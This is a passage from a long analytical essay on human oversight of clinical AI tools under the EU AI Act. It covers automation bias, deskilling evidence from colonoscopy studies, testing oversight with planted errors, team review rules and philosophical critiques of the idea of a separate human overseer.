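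Dividing the work may also help. In the 2026 update, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. The earlier meta-analysis had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. But division of labour can improve results by removing review. If the CT tool alone measured the volume of each bleed and the radiologist alone decided what it meant for the patient, the pair might perform very well on average even though nobody checked the measurements.

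### Whether skill survives

An overseer who rarely works without the machine may lose the ability to judge it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the video. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that began using such a tool in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had the tool's help. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

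The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies done without AI before its introduction, and in 22.4% of 648 done without it afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience cannot explain the fall.

The study was observational, so other explanations remain possible. It did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The patients also differed between the two periods. Among other differences, the later group included more men, who were more likely to have adenomas, and this makes the result more striking. However, the average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly.

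A prospective trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI tool, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The outcome was the number of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

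| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using the tool was statistically significant. The apparent gain after the tool was removed almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

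Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Both results could be right if people look less carefully while they are used to having help and recover when it is gone. That would reassure a hospital planning to withdraw a tool, but not one planning to keep it, whose overseers would always work under the conditions of the Polish study. Neither study tested how well doctors noticed polyps that the tool missed while it was running, which is the skill that oversight needs most.

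### A duty to enable awareness

Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that it places the duty on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the parties that should bear it. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls fatigue, workload, training and working conditions, which also contribute to the bias. For example, the hospital using the CT tool, not the tool's maker, decides whether to hire a second radiologist for the night shift.

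Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider can't meet the EU AI Act's provision on automation bias with a warning alone, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and somebody therefore has to check whether the measures work. They also read Article 26(2), which requires deployers to appoint competent, trained people and support them, in the light of Article 14. On this interpretation, a hospital must help its radiologists remain aware of automation bias as far as it controls the causes. This is plausible, but Article 26 doesn't mention the bias, and no court has yet had to decide the point.

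Even a strict duty would be hard to enforce. Suppose a radiologist accepts a wrong "no bleeding" result. She may have deferred to the tool, or she may have studied the scan and made the same mistake on her own, as the unaided Spanish doctors often did. A court couldn't tell which from one decision. Researchers detect the bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, which would usually be too slow and expensive to recreate for a lawsuit. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the information given to overseers and the time stamps of their decisions.

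For some decisions, nobody can say for certain what the right answer was, so nobody can count how many errors the overseer caught. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a recruitment system whose provider promises that the selection rate for any minority group will be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If the system shortlists three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the threshold. But an overseer might still consider the shortlist fair, and EU discrimination law does not adopt the provider's threshold.

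The duty could also do harm by making overseers too distrustful. A provider that wants to show it has fought automation bias has an incentive to make overseers doubt the system, for example by displaying prominent warnings. This may raise *d*, but it will probably raise *f* too, and with an accurate tool even a small rise in *f* can outweigh a large one in *d*. At an error rate of 5%, a warning that increased the share of errors caught from 40% to 60%, but doubled wrongful reversals from 3% to 6%, would raise the final error rate from 5.85% to 7.7%. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that legislators may have preferred human mistakes of this kind to a shift of power to machines, but they would rather the technical standards referred to current research on all the relevant biases, including people's tendency to distrust algorithms.

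### Checklists and planted errors

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways a regulator could test oversight, by inspecting the arrangements with a checklist or by measuring the results empirically. An auditor using a checklist might confirm that the overseer has received training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. In an empirical test, researchers would record whether overseers working with the system for a set period noticed faulty outputs and correctly overrode them.

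The checklist is easy to apply and repeat, but a hospital could pass it even if its radiologists caught no errors. The 44 physicians in the language-model trial would have satisfied the item on training, yet flawed advice still misled them. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the AI Act, warns that oversight may give only an illusion of control unless someone specifies the conditions that make it meaningful, and it proposes stress tests as part of the remedy.

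Empirical tests require expertise and money, and their results may not apply at another hospital. Langer and colleagues add that nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. They suggest combining the approaches by running an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear answer.

Measuring oversight also takes many cases. Suppose a hospital plants 12 errors, as in the mammography experiment, and its radiologists catch five. Their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 68%. With 100 planted errors and 40 caught, the range narrows to 31% to 50%. The hospital also needs to know how often its radiologists reverse correct answers. If they wrongly reversed 9 of 300, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 5.6%. For a tool that errs 5% of the time, *d*/*f* must exceed 19 for the radiologists to improve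 on it. Even with *d* fixed at 40%, the ratio could be anywhere from 7 to 25. A test with 400 cases might therefore not show whether the radiologists make the tool's results better or worse.

Smaller tests can still find serious failures. If radiologists caught none of 12 obvious planted bleeds, the hospital would know something was wrong without a larger sample. It would have to run the test on archived scans or intercept the planted errors before they reached a treating doctor. It should also plant only a few errors among many ordinary cases, because people who expect a third of the answers to be wrong will look harder than they do on a normal shift.

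### One reviewer or several

The experiments with planted errors, the mathematics predictions, the language-model trials and the simulated consultations all tested people one at a time. The colonoscopy studies measured the skill of individual doctors. None of these findings can show how a team would perform, which the formula suggests depends heavily on the team's rules.

Suppose a tool is wrong in 5% of cases, and two radiologists independently review its answers, each catching 40% of its errors and wrongly reversing 3% of its correct answers. The table shows the result.

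| Rule for reversing the tool | Errors caught | Correct answers spoiled | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist decides | 40% | 3% | 5.85% |
| Either of two may reverse | 64% | 5.9% | 7.4% |
| Both must agree to reverse | 16% | 0.09% | 4.3% |

Requiring two radiologists to agree before they override the tool improves its results, although either radiologist alone would make the results worse. The pair almost never overrides the tool, which is why the results improve, but they catch fewer of its errors than one radiologist would. If missed bleeds are much more harmful than false alarms, the hospital might still prefer to let either radiologist raise the alarm.

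Real colleagues are not fully independent, because they may find the same scans difficult and they influence each other. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. A second radiologist who knows the first one's answer may therefore add little.

Researchers can test such arrangements directly. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used double reading followed by a consensus discussion, first without AI and then with it after a six-week break. The much larger MASAI trial in Sweden compared two ways of organising breast screening, so it measured what patients receive from a whole service rather than what one reader notices.

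## The argument that the rules assume a separate individual

Most experiments on oversight gave one person a machine's answer and recorded whether that person accepted it. Critics think legislators pictured the same situation, and that it misrepresents much of medicine. They argue that a doctor who works with an AI tool every day makes decisions with it rather than judging its answers separately, so nobody can check the tool from outside.

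The lawyers Crootof, Kaminski and Price raised an early version of this complaint in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They argued that the law rarely treats a person and a machine working together as more than the sum of their parts. Policymakers notice that an algorithm lacks some ability, add a person who has it, and expect the strengths of the two to combine.

### The argument in four steps

The criticism can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

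1. Rules on human oversight require someone who can review a system's outputs and override them.
2. To review an output, a person needs a judgment that is separate from it.
3. In much clinical work, the clinician's judgment forms in exchange with the system.
4. The rules therefore describe a person who is often not there.

The anthropologist Roanne van Voorst (2025), in *Redefining intelligence*, comes closest to defending all of this, using fieldwork in hospitals.

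The argument depends largely on what "separate" means. A judgment could be separate because the person formed it without seeing the output, as Dr Costa does when she writes down her view of a referral first. It could also be separate simply because it can differ from the output, however the person reached it.

In the weaker sense, premise 2 is hard to deny, since someone who can only agree isn't reviewing anything. But premise 3 then doesn't undermine oversight, because two colleagues can discuss a case for an hour, change each other's minds several times and still end up disagreeing. In the stronger sense, premise 3 would show that the necessary judgment is missing, but premise 2 becomes doubtful. A mathematician who checks a student's proof forms her view of it by reading it, and she can still find mistakes in it.

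Baum and Laux take a position between the two. They hold that effective oversight presupposes an assessment "at least partially independent" of the system. Separateness is then a matter of degree, and premise 3 has to be assessed for each tool by asking how much of the doctor's view comes from other sources, such as the patient's skin, an older photograph or a colleague.

Critics say the rules assume an individual overseer, meaning one person, separate from the machine, who reviews a finished output. A law could make any one of these three assumptions without the others.

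### The overseer as a function

Computer scientists have written the whole assumption down as a formula. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, survey systems in which people and machines make decisions together, and treat human oversight as the simplest kind. The machine makes a prediction, a person verifies it, and the two are "independent of each other". The overseer is a function:

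*ρ*: *X* × *Y* × *Z* → {accept, reject}

*X* is the input, *Y* is the machine's prediction and *Z* is the person's expertise. In the survey's running example, *X* is a message on an online forum, *Y* is the machine's prediction that it is hate speech, and *Z* is what the moderator knows. For the CT tool, *X* would be the scan, *Y* the flag, and *Z* the radiologist's training and knowledge of the patient. A fuller version adds the machine itself as a fourth argument, for overseers who consider how it works, but Punzi and colleagues note that people often have no access to this information or ignore it.

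An overseer who rejects the prediction substitutes an answer of their own, which the survey models with a second function:

*h*: *X* × *Z* → *Y*′

The machine's prediction is not an input to *h*, so *h* represents an overseer whose judgment is entirely separate from the tool. A radiologist who rejected a flag would therefore write the same report she would have written if the tool had never existed.

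The second function often does not describe real readers accurately. In the experiment on brain aneurysms, inexperienced readers who had called a scan unremarkable without AI often changed their rating when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm. This dependence on the AI's answer is firmer evidence for premise 3 than any interview, though it concerns influence on a single reading.

Critics like van Voorst also have in mind a longer process, in which working with the tool changes *Z*. What a dermatologist knows today depends partly on what the tool told her last month and whether it proved right. The formula can accommodate this if *Z* is allowed to vary over time. On any given day, someone would still accept or reject the tool's output, but over the years her expertise might become a less independent check on it.

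Punzi and colleagues contrast oversight with two closer forms of cooperation. In "Learn to Abstain", a further machine step assigns each case to the person or the machine. In "Learn Together", the person and the machine repeatedly show each other their reasoning and correct it before they settle on a prediction. The survey classifies computer science research and does not interpret the AI Act, so the formula illustrates what the critics are attacking but is not evidence that legislators adopted it.

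### One person

Article 14 refers to "natural persons" in the plural, which gives little support to the first part of the assumption. The EDPS defines oversight as involving "at least one human operator", which also allows for more than one.

But several people are not necessarily a team. The two people who must "separately" verify a face match each do the same job alone. A meeting of cancer specialists works differently, because the members may settle on a treatment that none of them would have proposed alone. Article 14 allows for such a meeting but does not specify how its members should share what they know or resolve a disagreement. The plural is therefore evidence against the idea that there must be one overseer. It is weaker evidence against the idea that oversight happens in individual minds, because a hospital department can understand a system, interpret its output and stay aware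 of automation bias only through its members.

### Separate from the machine

The provision on automation bias is the best textual evidence for the second part of the argument. A warning against over-relying on an output makes sense only if the person has something else to rely on. A doctor whose entire view of a case came from the tool would have no view of her own for the bias to distort.

The same provision shows that legislators knew machines influence judgment. It concerns "automatically relying or over-relying" on an output, which implies that considered, moderate reliance is acceptable. It also singles out systems that supply "information or recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons", where such influence is to be expected. It does not require overseers to form their views before they see the output.

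Article 14 even allows for overseers understanding a system partly through the system itself. They must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking account of the "interpretation tools and methods available". One such tool might be a coloured overlay, drawn by the same software, that shows which part of a scan most affected the result.

To override an AI tool, a person must be able to act separately from it, more than think separately from it. A radiologist might reverse the tool's flag because she sees no blood, because the patient's history explains the bright spot, or because the tool reported low confidence. In the last case, she still overrules the tool even though it supplied her reason.

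Overseers must also be able to decide not to use the system "in any particular situation". This requirement comes closer to the strong sense of separateness, because it seems to assume there is another way to do the work. A radiologist can read the scan herself, but if someone's job is to act on patterns that only a machine can find, declining to use the system means leaving the job undone. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" may soften the requirement, but they don't specify who should do the checking instead.

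Together, these provisions require a person who can disagree with the machine and has some basis for doing so, but they do not require that person's thinking to be free of the machine's influence.

### A finished output

The phrase "disregard, override or reverse the output" in Article 14 of the EU AI Act sounds like something a person does at the end of the process. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) object that Article 14 and Article 22 of the GDPR both take a "simplistic view" of how people and machines can work together. They model the human as an oracle, a term from the theory of computation for a source that a program can consult for answers. The important features of the model are how often the program consults the human and what it does with the reply.

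Their example is a route planner. In "trivial monitoring", the planner presents one route and the driver can only accept or refuse it. In "endpoint action", it presents several and the driver's choice determines the route. In "involved interaction", the driver and planner work out the journey together, including when to leave and where to stop, and each answer affects what the planner calculates next. The number of exchanges has no fixed limit.

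The line between the last two is less clear in practice than in theory. Suppose the planner asks the driver 20 yes-or-no questions, fixed in advance. It could instead work out a route for every combination of answers and let the driver pick one at the end, which would count as endpoint action. But the list would have 2²⁰ entries, just over a million, which is too many for any driver to use. Whether a person can review a finished output therefore depends partly on how much they can take in.

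Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system while it is in use, monitor its operation and intervene in it, so oversight is not confined to the end. Baum and Laux point out that the Act's definition of an AI system also counts recommendations and other content as outputs. When a doctor discusses a patient with a language model, each reply is an output that she can disregard, even before the diagnosis is settled.

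Article 14 has no provision about the sequence of replies. A doctor might reasonably accept each of ten replies and arrive at a diagnosis that she would have rejected if the model had proposed it at the start. Being able to override any single reply would not help her much, because none was clearly wrong.

Closer exchange could also make oversight easier. Chiodo and colleagues argue that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, because every question the program asks reveals something about what it is doing. The exchange splits one large black box into smaller ones, with a person involved between them. If they are right, premise 3 describes an opportunity as well as a problem, because a doctor who works through a case with a tool sees more of its reasoning than one who receives only a verdict. The tool also has more chances to influence her, and their formal argument can't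 establish which effect is larger.

### The dermatologists' "thinking buddy"

The fieldwork behind premise 3 began as a study of digital healthcare in the Netherlands, Estonia, Israel and the United Kingdom in 2021 and 2022. It continued as HEALTH-AI, a six-country project that runs until 2028. For the 2025 paper, van Voorst used material from two Dutch and two Estonian hospitals. She interviewed medical staff, talked with them informally, and watched them at work and in canteens and staff rooms. Participants introduced her to other participants (snowball sampling). She studied professionals, not patients, and does not say how many people she interviewed.

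The paper opens with a cardiologist whose screen marks high-risk patients in red, meaning someone should phone them that morning. The cardiologist might not call them, and explained that "we negotiate, me and my digital colleague here", until they reach a sound decision together.

The main Dutch case concerns a tool that estimates the risk of skin cancer from photographs of moles. Its designers had told van Voorst that it gave doctors clear guidance through numbers and colours, so she asked a dermatologist what percentage would lead him to treat a patient. He replied that it didn't work like that. His work began when he saw an extremely high number, because he then had to find out whether the alarm was valid or the system had "gone haywire".

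He had reason to be suspicious. The dermatologists knew that in pilot studies the tool had rarely missed a cancer but had often raised false alarms. When he saw one alarming result, he enlarged the photograph and decided to see the patient in person before doing anything. He could not explain exactly why. "You just know," said another doctor, who had finished medical training about three years earlier.

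The doctors talked about the software as they might talk about a colleague. One dermatologist called it "my thinking buddy". Doctors who suspected a false alarm would tell the screen, "well, I don't believe you".

Van Voorst interprets this with two ideas from the anthropology of care. The first is "tinkering", the constant small adjustments carers make to work out what suits a particular patient. The second is the "mechanical sixth sense" that the anthropologist Jeannette Pols found among Dutch nurses who monitored patients remotely. The nurses could not smell an unwashed patient or see the dirty dishes, so they learned to sense trouble from the data and contacted patients more often when something seemed odd. Van Voorst argues that doctor and algorithm tinker together in the dermatology clinic. If a patient is called in after an alarm and turns out to be healthy, the doctor may trust the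 tool a little less next time. The doctor's feedback also helps improve the tool.

She concludes that a "hybrid decision-making unit" of human and machine makes the decisions, and that it is very hard to tell who contributed what. The two would probably have decided differently if they had worked separately. The usual picture of oversight, with "two actors, working detached from each other", therefore misrepresents what happens in the clinic.

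### A laboratory where nobody could check

In the Estonian case, a laboratory that studied rare diseases used an AI system to search large sets of blood samples for patterns, such as a disease being more common among people of a certain ethnic background. No human had done this work before or could have done it. According to the physicians, doctors in Estonia had detected more rare diseases since the system arrived.

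Staff readily described themselves as overseers and said that the AI should never work autonomously. But none of them understood how it worked or knew exactly what data its developer had trained it on. The department head laughed at the idea that it might make a mistake and said, "Only us, humans make mistakes." In the one meeting van Voorst attended, and in conversations over coffee, staff treated its results as facts from which to start a grant application or an article. When she asked one researcher whether somebody should act as the human overseer, the researcher wondered how that could be possible, because the researcher had no idea what the AI did.

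A doctoral student had built the system with funding from a pharmaceutical company, which wanted it to detect diseases for which the company had, or was developing, treatments. The staff seemed to have forgotten this or never to have known it. Van Voorst does not claim that the system made errors, but checking its results one by one would not have exposed its bias, which lay in the diseases it never looked for.

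She acknowledges that the two cases are not a fair comparison, because the laboratory staff rarely saw patients and so had little chance to develop intuition about them. She concludes that where clinicians cannot understand a system, regulations should make clear that they should not oversee it, and that somebody has to work out who should.

### What the fieldwork can support

Two settings are too few to show how common this way of working is, yet premise 3 refers to "much" clinical work and the conclusion to "often". Snowball sampling makes this harder still, because people tend to recommend colleagues who share their interests. Ethnography is good for learning how something happens and what it means to those involved, but a claim about frequency needs a different kind of study.

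The Dutch case also fits a less radical interpretation, in which the doctor and the tool remain separate. A doctor who tells the screen "I don't believe you" and calls the patient in is overriding the tool, or at least declining to act on its output until she has better evidence. She can get that evidence without the tool, by examining the mole and asking how long it has been there. In another scene, the dermatologist showed van Voorst a photograph of a mole he considered clearly harmless and added that the algorithm confirmed it. He would speak of confirmation only if he regarded his opinion as distinct from the machine's. Calling a tool a buddy shows how a doctor feels about it, and people also argue with tools they regard as separate from themselves, such as satellite navigation.

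The difficulty of saying who contributed what also does not mean that nobody oversees the tool. Suppose the tool raises an alarm about 100 moles, of which 10 are cancerous. The dermatologists examine all 100 patients, correctly clear 70 of the 90 with harmless moles, and wrongly clear one with cancer. They have spared 70 people unnecessary treatment but missed one cancer. A hospital could count these results without deciding whether the judgment belonged to the doctor, the machine or both. Van Voorst reports that the dermatologists disagreed with the tool, but she gives no such figures, so readers cannot tell whether they disagreed in the right cases. She also does not report how carefully they examined moles the tool scored low, which would include any cancers it missed.

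The Estonian case shows that oversight failed, not that it was impossible. The staff lacked the understanding that Article 14 requires providers to make possible. If the Act applied to this laboratory, an inspector would find a breach rather than a gap in the rules. The Act might not apply, because it excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

Someone could also have checked the system without repeating its work. The laboratory might have mixed in samples from patients whose diagnoses it already knew and counted how many the system found, or used an established test on some of the people the system identified. An overseer doesn't need to be able to do the machine's task if there is another way to check whether the machine did it correctly.

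This points to a gap between the premises and the conclusion. The rules require a hospital to have an overseer, whether or not it already has one. Similarly, a law requiring lifeguards at swimming pools is not made mistaken by the fact that some pools have none. Premise 3 would count against the rules only if it showed that suitable people could not exist, or that hospitals could not reasonably provide them.

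The EDPS agrees with the critics that a system's suggestions can make human decisions "co-dependent on machine processes", but it treats this as a reason to change how people work. Its examples include radiology departments that encourage clinicians to make an initial judgment before they see the system's recommendation. On this approach, a hospital has to create and maintain separate judgment, and the critics' evidence shows why it can't take that judgment for granted.

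### Oversight as contestation

*Dis/ordering AI–Human Oversight* (Santuber, Costa Morais and Tica, 2026) makes a more sweeping critique, rejecting the separation of human and machine altogether. It draws on the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who argued in 1958 that people and technical objects continually shape each other. Simondon used "alienation" for the estrangement that arises when people fail to understand the machines they live with. The paper argues that Article 14 deepens this estrangement by presenting the human as a controller standing above the machine.

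They also object that Article 14 reduces the overseer to an isolated "human unit", an interchangeable operator with a "binary yes/no logic" who does not negotiate with anyone about what an output means. They argue that the system's developers can avoid accountability because the law focuses on the operator.

They propose treating oversight as contestation instead. They argue that law depends on the possibility of dispute, since its language is ambiguous and people can argue about how it applies, whereas an AI output appears simply accurate or inaccurate. In their view, oversight should therefore give people a way to challenge the machine's interpretation of the world together, even when the machine works as intended.

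They built an installation to explore the idea and showed it at the Ars Electronica festival in Linz in 2025. Visitors faced 33 screen modules and 34 glowing red buttons. The screens played military, police and surveillance footage, which computer-vision software searched for weapons, armed officers and protests. Pressing a button might start a search for threats or draw boxes around objects, but no button stopped the system. The artists had randomised the effects and supplied no manual, so visitors had to discuss what was happening and try things out.

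The installation makes it easy to imagine the weakness of a lone operator with a stop button. But its designers made it confusing on purpose, and it is not evidence about hospitals.

The critique misreads Article 14 in several places. It describes oversight as the task of "a natural person", but the operative text uses the plural. The yes/no logic fits the formula in Punzi and colleagues better than it fits Article 14, which also covers understanding, monitoring and interpretation. Santuber and colleagues also claim that Article 14's idea of supervision presupposes that the machine does not influence human decisions, but the article includes a clause on automation bias precisely because the machine does influence them.

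The philosophy is also hard to reconcile with the proposal. Santuber and colleagues write that "there are no individuals, only relational processes". But contestation needs someone who can disagree with the machine, and who is therefore separate from it in the weak sense. If people and machines were so intertwined that nobody could disagree, contestation would fail for the same reason as oversight.

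Their point about who takes part is stronger. Under the AI Act, the deployer chooses the overseers, and Article 14 gives no role to the patient or job applicant whose case the system handles. An overseer can be competent, attentive and independent of the machine and still share the hospital's view of which mistakes matter. The limited rights to contest a decision described earlier, which come from elsewhere in EU law, apply only after the decision and are held by individuals. If a group of patients thought that the CT tool's threshold favoured short waiting times over finding small bleeds, Article 14 would give them no role in overseeing the tool.

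### Which human the law has in mind

In a 2026 book chapter, *Lost in the loop*, the legal scholar Jake Goldenfein asks which person the law refers to when it calls for a human. A follow-up paper, *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making), presented in August 2026, argues that the question has no single answer. Some laws require a final decision-maker, some require a system operator, and some treat the overseer as a "supply chain input". Each form places the person in a different relationship to the organisation that controls the machine and distributes accountability differently.

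Goldenfein blames much of the confusion about oversight on research that treats it as generic, with experimenters generalising from stylised simulations and philosophers defending human agency without looking at real systems. Organisations use oversight requirements as a management tool, to balance efficiency against compliance and liability. Goldenfein overstates the evidence in claiming that studies consistently find no improvement in performance from human oversight. In the large 2024 meta-analysis, people and AI together did better than the AI alone where people were already better judges than the AI.

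The distinction between legal forms matters to this argument because the laws make different assumptions. Article 14 seems to be written mainly for a system operator who understands the system, watches it and can step in. Its wording allows this person to be one of several and to learn from the machine.

American medical rules come much closer to the picture that critics attack. Arizona's law on insurance refusals requires a medical director's independent judgment and appears to call for a final decision-maker. The FDA's exemption for decision support depends on whether a professional can review a recommendation independently. Both rules refer to an individual and independence, and both concern a recommendation that is already complete. If an insurer's software summarised the patient's records, highlighted the relevant passages and drafted the reasons for refusal, the medical director might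 read every word and still see the case only as the software had arranged it. Arizona's rule against relying solely on anyone else's recommendation would not obviously cover this, because the influence would come from the summary.

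## When the overseer thinks through the system

A medical director who sees a case only as the software presents it can still reject the software's recommendation, but may struggle to notice what the software left out. For such situations, Baum and Laux propose asking whether the person could in principle have formed the same judgment by independent means. If so, the judgment is complementary, meaning the system added information to a view the person could have reached without it. The judgment is hybrid if it could not have had the same content without the system's representations, such as a score or a coloured boundary.

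Their example of a complementary judgment comes from breast screening. An AI system flags possible abnormalities on a mammogram, and a radiologist reviews the image and the patient's history before deciding whether to order more tests. She could have spotted the same possible abnormalities by looking at the image herself.

People can work closely together without forming a hybrid judgment. A surgeon and an anaesthetist depend on each other throughout an operation, yet each forms a separate view of the patient. *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making* (Luo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses "collaboration" only for cases where person and machine adjust to each other, not for those where the person merely accepts or rejects outputs. Such an exchange can still be complementary if the person bases her view on her own evidence. It may become hybrid over time, because users learn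 how a system tends to behave while the system adapts to their habits.

"Complementarity" is a separate idea, which *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines as the claim that a person supported by AI can outperform either working alone. This gain may be absent when a judgment is complementary and large when it is hybrid.

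The test is harder to apply than it looks because the result depends on which system it concerns. A radiologist can't see blood inside a skull without a scanner, so her judgment is always hybrid in relation to the scanner. She can still check an AI tool that reads the same images. The important question for oversight is whether she depends on the system she is supposed to check. However, because she and the tool share the scanner, a blurred image can mislead both.

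Baum and Laux also accept that the distinction is a matter of degree.

### Four combinations

The test concerns how a person forms a judgment, which does not depend on whether they are in or on the loop. Baum and Laux therefore give an example of each of the four combinations.

A judge deciding on parole receives a score for the risk that the prisoner will reoffend. The judge is in the loop, because there is no decision until the judge makes one. The judgment is complementary, because the judge also has the case file, the law and a personal impression of the prisoner, and could have reached the same decision from these alone. The score may still strongly influence the decision. Baum and Laux cite work by Green and Chen showing that risk scores can change people's decisions and sometimes make them worse or less fair.

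A surgeon using an augmented-reality system is also in the loop, but her judgment is a hybrid of her own perception and the system's output. The system combines earlier scans, live sensor data and an AI's classification of the tissue, and displays the result over her view of the patient. She sees boundaries and danger zones she could not otherwise distinguish, and cuts accordingly. If the overlay were two millimetres out of place, she would see the edge of a tumour in the wrong position and might have no reason to suspect an error.

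In a warehouse, robots move and pick items on their own while an operator watches a dashboard and camera feeds. The operator is on the loop and steps in when his own assessment of the warehouse calls for it, so his judgment is complementary to the system's. To judge in this way, he needs evidence of his own. If the cameras failed and he had only the robots' reports of their positions, he would find it much harder to tell that a robot was lost.

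In the last case, the most troubling for oversight, an early-warning system in an intensive care unit monitors patients and raises alerts. A clinician on the loop can override its priorities, adjust the alarm thresholds or call a senior colleague when the system misses something. After long use, however, its predictions have changed her own sense of which patients are in danger. Baum and Laux classify her judgment as hybrid even when she overrides an alert, because she relies on ideas of risk that she absorbed from the system. If the system relies heavily on fever to detect infection and she has come to do the same, both may overlook an elderly patient who has a serious infection but no fever.

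The evidence that overseers come to think through the system is suggestive at best. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have adopted the tool's way of identifying clots, learned when to trust it, or stopped questioning its findings. The rejection rate cannot distinguish between these explanations.

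### Tools as parts of the mind

Baum and Laux describe hybrid judgment as the product of an "integrated cognitive system", an idea they take from a philosophical debate about whether thinking can happen partly outside the head. Clark and Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that it can. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape mentally takes about a second. Rotating it on the screen takes about a third of that, including the time to select the button, and players often do it to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant performed the same rotation, most people would call it part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers saw no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

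Clark and Chalmers extended the argument to beliefs. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries, and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers held that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it. In their view, the notebook's contents count as his beliefs because he consults it constantly, can get at it easily and automatically accepts what he reads in it.

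Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, mocked this reasoning with a riddle in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accused Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", or concluding that something is part of a person's thinking because it interacts closely with that thinking. Nerve cells make muscles contract, for example, but are not part of the muscles. Adams and Aizawa proposed that thinking must involve content whose meaning, unlike a stop sign's, does not come from convention. The coloured line in the surgeon's view means "edge of the tumour" only because the designers gave it that meaning, so on this account it would influence her judgment without being part of it.

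Clark answered Adams and Aizawa in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*. According to a blog post on the exchange, *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010), he found it "almost unintelligible" to ask whether a mere part of a thinking system is itself cognitive. A single neuron doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4 any more than a pencil does. His claim was about the system that the mathematician and pencil form together. Adams and Aizawa admitted that psychology has no settled theory of what makes a process cognitive, so neither side could appeal to one.

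Oversight does not depend on whether the system is part of the overseer's mind. If a thermometer reads two degrees too low, a nurse who relies on it will miss a fever whether or not the thermometer is part of her mind. Baum and Laux use the philosophical term only in a functional sense, and their definition covers judgments that merely depend on the machine's representations.

Otto's automatic acceptance of his notebook matters more. In a later version of the conditions, quoted by Adams and Aizawa, Clark says that information from a resource like the notebook should not usually face "critical scrutiny", unlike other people's opinions. An overseer's job is to apply that scrutiny. A radiologist who trusted a tool as readily as her own memory would come close to meeting Clark's condition, and would therefore be a poor overseer of the tool. The Dutch dermatologists who told their screen that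 they did not believe it treated it more like another person.

The literary scholar Katherine Hayles goes further than Clark and Chalmers. *Literary Texts as Cognitive Assemblages* (Hayles, 2018) describes a cognitive assemblage as a shifting network in which people and machines interpret information and pass it on. Hayles regards someone taking notes on a tablet at a conference as a component of a network that also includes the computers, the power grid and the water supply, even if that person feels autonomous. She told the online magazine Right Click Save that it is a "disastrous mistake" to think that only humans have agency in such networks.

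This picture is a useful reminder that a hospital's decisions also depend on people who never meet the patient, such as the engineers who update its software. But it doesn't help much in choosing an overseer. The judge, the surgeon, the warehouse operator and the clinician all belong to cognitive assemblages, but some are much better placed than others to notice a machine's mistake.

### The CT scan before and after the mark

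Suppose the radiologist opens a head scan with the CT tool's marks hidden and judges it normal. Her judgment is complementary because she formed it from the images and the patient's history. She then displays the marks and sees that the tool has highlighted a thin line along the edge of the brain. She looks again, recognises blood and changes her report.

The mark clearly changed her mind. By Baum and Laux's test, though, the second judgment is also complementary, because the test depends only on what she could have done, and she could have found the bleed herself by looking harder. A complementary judgment may therefore be far from independent in practice, as it was for the inexperienced readers in the aneurysm experiment.

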